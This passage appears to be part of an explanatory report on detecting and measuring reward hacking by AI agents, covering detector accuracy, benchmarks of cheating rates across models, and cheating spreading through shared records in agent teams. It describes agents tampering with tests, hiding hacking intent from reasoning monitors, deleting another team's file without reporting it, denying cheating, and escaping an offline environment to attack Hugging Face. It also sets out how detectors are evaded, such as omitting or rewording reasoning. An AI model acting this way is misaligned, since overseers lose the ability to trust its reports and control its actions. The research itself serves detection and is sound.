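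The full system also tracks how well the judge agrees with people and checks for invalid reasoning. On 1,200 labelled pairs of answers, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, with false alarms on 6.2% of honest answers. These precision and recall figures are the same as those for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, while the averages across all eight are about 72% and 76%. The system typically raised an alarm three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality, which would give a team time to intervene.

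The stress test contributed only part of this. Removing it lowered a combined score for precision and recall from 0.734 to 0.694. Its value for reinforcement learning agents is even less clear. The 2026 paper attributes 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 runs to the stress test, but the 2025 version reported the same figures for the six detectors, which did not change any conditions.

### Cheaper detection

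A large language model can judge transcripts well, but running one on every transcript is expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a much smaller network, with about 14 million parameters, on a laptop. They estimate that it costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run as a large model. Their data came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at command-line tasks. After removing runs that gave away the answer, they had 7,114 runs left and kept 690 of them for testing.

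With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of honest runs, the small network caught 83% of the hacks. On an easier set of 442 runs, a large model caught 71% at the same false-alarm rate, while the small network caught 91%.

Both detectors relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Without that text, the small network caught only 8.5% of hacks. A new network trained on actions alone caught 23%. When a language model rewrote the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral language, seven escaped detection. In an artificial sequence, changing a single token (a word or piece of a word) raised the estimated probability of hacking from 0.3% to 87.7%.

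The data may also make the task look easier than it is. The agents in the hacking runs had instructions to hack, and a language model then rewrote their messages to remove the evidence. The honest runs were apparently not rewritten, so the network may have learned partly to recognise the rewriter's style.

| Detector | Labelled test data | Hacks caught | False alarms on honest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
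| Six detectors, Shihab and colleagues | 2,156 runs | 81.7% | About 6% |
| Stress-test system, Akter and colleagues | 1,200 pairs of answers | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Small network, Belenky and colleagues | 690 runs | 83.0% | 5% |
| Same network without written reasoning | 690 runs | 8.5% | 5% |

The 6% false alarm rate in the top row is calculated from the reported precision, recall and share of hacks. Even a rate this low produces mostly false alarms when hacking is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved hacking, a detector with the top row's rates would catch 82 of them and raise about 600 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. A team could use the detector to choose which transcripts to read, but shouldn't treat each alarm as proof of hacking.

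### Why a detector makes a poor reward

If a team penalizes the agent for every run its detector flags, the detector becomes part of the reward. The agent can then avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by hacking in ways the detector misses.

Suppose honest work on a hard task earns an average of 0.6 and a hack earns 1. The table subtracts 1 for each flag and uses the small network's detection rates.

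| Behaviour | Original reward | Chance of a flag | Expected reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 5% | 0.55 |
| Hack with written reasoning | 1 | 83% | 0.17 |
| Hack without written reasoning | 1 | 8.5% | 0.915 |

The penalty makes the open hack the worst option, but the silent hack still earns the most. Honest work would earn more than the silent hack only if the penalty were above about 11.4, and at that level false alarms would remove nearly all the reward for honest work.

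In experiments, agents have learned to hide their hacking in this way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read the reasoning of coding agents. The monitor could detect hacking, but after the researchers added it to the reward and trained hard, the agents kept hacking and no longer revealed the intent in their reasoning. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to conceal hacking even when the penalty applied only to their final actions. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward therefore may not prevent concealment.

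It is safer to respond to an alarm by pausing training and repairing the reward or the environment. Even this somewhat favors policies that evade the detector. A team that restarts training 20 times and keeps the first policy to raise no alarm may have selected one whose reward hacking the detector misses. The team can check for this with a second detector that it doesn't use in these decisions.

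### How often current language-model agents cheat

Many language-model agents now learn partly by reinforcement learning, often on tasks with automatic scoring. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of how often such agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

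Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In the table, the rates for the two GPT-6.2 models and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's page, and the other rates come from Faisal.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
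| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal reports 16.6% to 44.1% for the four models with downloadable weights. The estimates are rough (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little, but the difference between 1% and 50% is far too large to be noise.

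Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan funds the public tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

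A low cheating rate may not carry over to harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that required software tools and offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Making the environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents still completed as many tasks. In 72% of the cheating runs, the written reasoning included an explicit rationale, so a monitor that looked only for such rationales would miss more than a quarter of those runs.

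Asking a model whether it cheated is also an unreliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and a language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many runs went well, so the data can't show how often agents reward hack.

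Reward hacking has caused serious harm outside a test at least once. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

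### Cheating in teams of agents

Most benchmarks test one agent at a time, which may understate how often agents cheat when they can see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments to study this in 2026, with 20,111 agents (counting an agent once for each round it took part in). Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Vaid forbade agents to write code to fit particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

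In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs. A program was labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The table combines results from several experiments, all using the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that programs passing the visible tests are accepted | 44% |
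| A record with only honest programs | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, and that the record also gives them working code for a test no program can pass without cheating. The second explanation would explain why agents copied rejected cheats too.

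These experiments measured behaviour during use. The models' weights were fixed, so no agent received a reward for cheating or learned from it as a policy does during training. The accepted cheat affected an agent only through the text it read. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A team can therefore address the cheating by changing what agents see, as well as by retraining. But if developers later train on the accepted programs, the cheating could become part of the policy, a question Vaid leaves open.

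Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the cheat was already marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before that decision. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but the experiments did not test this.

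The effect of seeing an accepted cheat depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw one, while the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% after a single example. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show that cheating can spread through a shared record, but they don't measure how often it does in working teams.

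### Keeping a record of a deployed system

A deployed system can drift from its purpose as its users, data or reward change, and the people monitoring it may not have designed it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that each system's owners keep an up-to-date document describing what the system is meant to achieve, what its reward measures, how they tested it and whom it affects. They also describe known failures, including earlier cases of reward hacking in the same field, and how the design avoids them.

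The template separates the measures in the reward from *oversight metrics*, which the owners track but do not optimise. The owners must explain why each oversight metric is not part of the reward. For the invented coding agent, the share of hidden tests passed would be an oversight metric, because training on it would destroy its value as a check.

The report names the organisation responsible for the system and gives its contact details. That organisation reviews the report and must state whether and how users can contest the system's decisions. The organisation may be slow to record its own mistakes, so a reviewer from outside the team that trains the system would make the report more trustworthy.

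The owners set a schedule for reviewing the report and list events that should prompt an earlier review. For the coding agent, one such event might be a gap of more than 10 points between its scores on visible and hidden tests. Each revision goes into a log with its date and reason, so that a later team can see whether the reward changed because the task did or because the agent had found a loophole. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with examples such as a chatbot and a traffic controller, but they don't test whether keeping a report helps teams catch reward hacking sooner.
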